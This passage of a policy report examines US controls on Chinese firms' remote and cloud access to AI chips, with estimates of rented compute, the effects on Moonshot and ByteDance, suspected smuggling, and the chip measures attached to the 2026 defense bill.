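The Chinese government objects to the controls as a whole. In July 2026 it denounced three chip measures that members of Congress wanted to add to the annual defense bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). US rules do disrupt trade between third countries, as Southeast Asian banks and data center companies found in November. China's conduct weakens the complaint somewhat, since its officials have kept hundreds of thousands of licensed Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. But those officials are controlling what enters China's own market, while the US rules restrict what a Malaysian company may do with its servers.

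Other critics have doubted whether cloud controls can work. CNAS (2023) advised against general controls on Chinese entities' cloud access, because they did not appear feasible and might have adverse consequences. Three years later, the Carnegie Endowment thought success would depend on the scope of the restrictions, technical enforcement and difficult questions of definition. The remote access rule avoids some of these problems by regulating the supply of hardware and setting a minimum size. A government can find a cluster of several hundred B200s more easily than a customer who rents eight, although it still has to know who the cluster's customer is.

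### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

No government or company has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. The most detailed estimate is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for the policy newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026. Zakaria converted every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as a little more than two.

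| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented or used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The four medians add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and remote use makes up more than a third of that. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would be worth about 82,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the estimate for remote use. The biggest uncertainty in that estimate is the Oracle cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses.

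Zakaria estimated remote use with a Monte Carlo simulation. Press reports and tender documents were used to assign each known cluster and region a range of plausible sizes, and a multiplier was added for undiscovered clusters. A computer repeatedly picked random values from the ranges and added them up, producing a spread of totals. The method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it cannot improve a guess about undiscovered clusters. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

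Nick Corvino checked the total from the opposite direction in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating the computing power that Chinese AI services and training runs need. The calculation was:

1. Serving all users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so companies need about 431,000 of them.
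2. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
3. If only 20% of China's whole stock is working at any moment, because the rest is in transit, being installed, idle or in reserve, the stock is about 2.8 million.

The near-exact match between the two totals is weak confirmation, because Corvino considered 10% to 30% plausible in the last step, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The calculation also does not separate chips in China from chips abroad, so it does not directly measure renting.

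The May 2026 blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a third estimate of Chinese remote use, with a much wider range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main US cloud companies hold and subtracts what American AI labs rent. The top of the range would be nearly half of all the advanced AI computing power sold since 2022, which is hard to believe. The bottom is close to the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, so several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable minimum for the spring of 2026.

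US policy looks inconsistent beside these figures. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed roughly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, mostly or entirely at least as fast as an H100. The licences therefore allowed China nearly as much computing power as the median estimate for everything its companies were using abroad. Few of those chips had arrived by the time BIS moved against renting, and the rented chips include many B200s, which are better for training. Still, if the aim is to keep chips where the United States can watch them, it is hard to justify preferring sales to China over rentals abroad.

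### What losing overseas chips would cost

In November 2026 The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Outsiders cannot check that forecast, and Moonshot itself might not know how long the gap would be, since it would presumably look for substitutes.

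A doubling to a year would imply that Moonshot now releases a major model every six months. If so, its newest model is three months old on average, and with yearly releases it would be six months old. The slower schedule alone would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, and up to six months further behind just before a new release. Its models might also be worse if it had to train them with less computing power.

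Moonshot's progress was one reason the US government acted. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A White House official accused the company of obtaining banned chips illegally and using others remotely through Thailand. Days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for more Nvidia capacity in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*), where the remote access rule also applies.

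ByteDance would probably suffer less than Moonshot. It has far more money, some H200s and several chip projects of its own, and it can divert older Nvidia chips from recommendations to AI. But it also has more to replace, and it cannot quickly buy a substitute for a large Blackwell cluster. Both companies would lose less if BIS grants some licenses or if they find capacity in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad.

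Some of the harm falls on companies outside China. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Data centers with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Some of this disruption may be temporary, because companies often stop shipping while their lawyers review a new rule, but it also delays local businesses that have no Chinese customers.

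### Whether the same reasoning applies to Qualcomm

If computing power matters more than who owns the chips, it should also matter more than who designed them. Two million of the small, unrestricted chips in the hypothetical example above would together have the arithmetic speed of about 200,000 H100s. That is more than twice the planned Malaysian cluster and a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese remote use.

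If renting computing power to Chinese companies is better for the United States than selling them chips, then a custom chip is worse than renting. ByteDance would own the chips, could install them in China and could keep using them even if the US government ordered Qualcomm to stop work. Qualcomm would probably keep the details of its most valuable circuit blocks to itself, but ByteDance's engineers would still learn enough from the project to make their next design easier.

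However, there are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Custom chips below the thresholds would be much slower than B200s and harder to combine for training a large model. If they turn out to be video processors or ordinary CPUs, they would add almost nothing to ByteDance's ability to train AI. Also, banning only Qualcomm's help would probably send the work to MediaTek in Taiwan, so an American company would lose the revenue and ByteDance would still get the chip.

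The US government could avoid that problem by lowering the thresholds, because they apply to chips that MediaTek designs and TSMC makes as well as to Qualcomm's. It would then have to decide how much slow hardware amounts to a threat, and much lower thresholds would also cover many ordinary servers. The sales rules currently apply to each chip separately, but the government could instead limit the total computing power of the chips a Chinese customer buys, as the remote access rule does for chips the customer rents. Anyone who thinks having access to chips is equivalent to possessing them should, to be consistent, support such a limit.

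The argument about Huawei also applies to Qualcomm. ByteDance is developing its own chips partly because it cannot rely on Nvidia, and closing the rental route gives it another reason to continue. An American partner would keep some of the revenue and knowledge in the United States, but would also help ByteDance become less dependent on CUDA. Since the Chinese government wants its companies to stop relying on American technology, a partnership with Qualcomm may only delay their move away from it.

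### Megaspeed and suspected smuggling

Leasing and smuggling are legally very different, although politicians often discuss them together. A lawful lease leaves the chips where they are, whereas smuggling moves controlled chips to China without a license, which was illegal long before the remote access rule. According to Stanciuc, BIS's August review kept separate lists of the countries where each was happening.

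The Megaspeed case blurred the difference, because US officials suspect the Singapore company of diverting chips to China as well as renting them to Chinese customers.

Huang told the Senate hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The suspicions about Megaspeed remain unproven, and the reports on ByteDance's leases from Aolani and Nscale do not suggest that any of the leased chips went to China.

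Many chips seem to have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate relied mainly on indictments and news reports and left out chip rentals, which US rules generally allowed. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Some of the gap could arise because countries count trade differently.

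Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.2 million H200s. They also used private data, so their figure is hard to check.

Smuggling is a reason to track chips better, which would not affect legitimate leases. It supports limiting leases only if firms that lease computing power to Chinese companies are more likely to divert their chips, or if inspectors cannot tell leasing from smuggling. The accusations against Megaspeed make that plausible, but suspicion of one company is weak evidence about the others.

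### What Congress has done

Before the rule, Congress had focused on giving BIS clear authority over cloud computing. The Remote Access Security Act would bring certain kinds of foreign remote access under export control law, and cloud companies would have to check customers' identities more carefully. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised version with bipartisan support, according to the Carnegie Endowment, while industry groups and foreign governments objected to such broad authority over an international service. The Senate had not acted by August. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

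The bill could still close two gaps in BIS's remote access rule. A law that covered remote access directly could reach chips that are already in place and chips that never leave the United States. A later administration would also find a law harder to drop than a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped.

After the rule, attention shifted to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Members often attach other measures to it for that reason. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott had signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. His was the last approval they needed before joining the package, according to Faisal, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The position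 on 4 December was as follows:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Due to join the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Due to join the defense bill |
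| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | Due to join the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over some remote access | Passed the House but not yet law |

The remote access language in the AI Overwatch Act came from Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. If that language survives, ByteDance's leases would be subject to a statute as well as a BIS rule. The MATCH Act is partly an answer to the argument about Huawei, because it would make it harder for Chinese factories to meet the demand that the other controls create. As Faisal describes them, none of the three measures deals with American companies that design below-threshold chips for Chinese customers.

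In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued for leaving chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. His side won a similar dispute in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the package. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, accused Nvidia of having spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claiming to support it.

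As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill but expected to do so within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.
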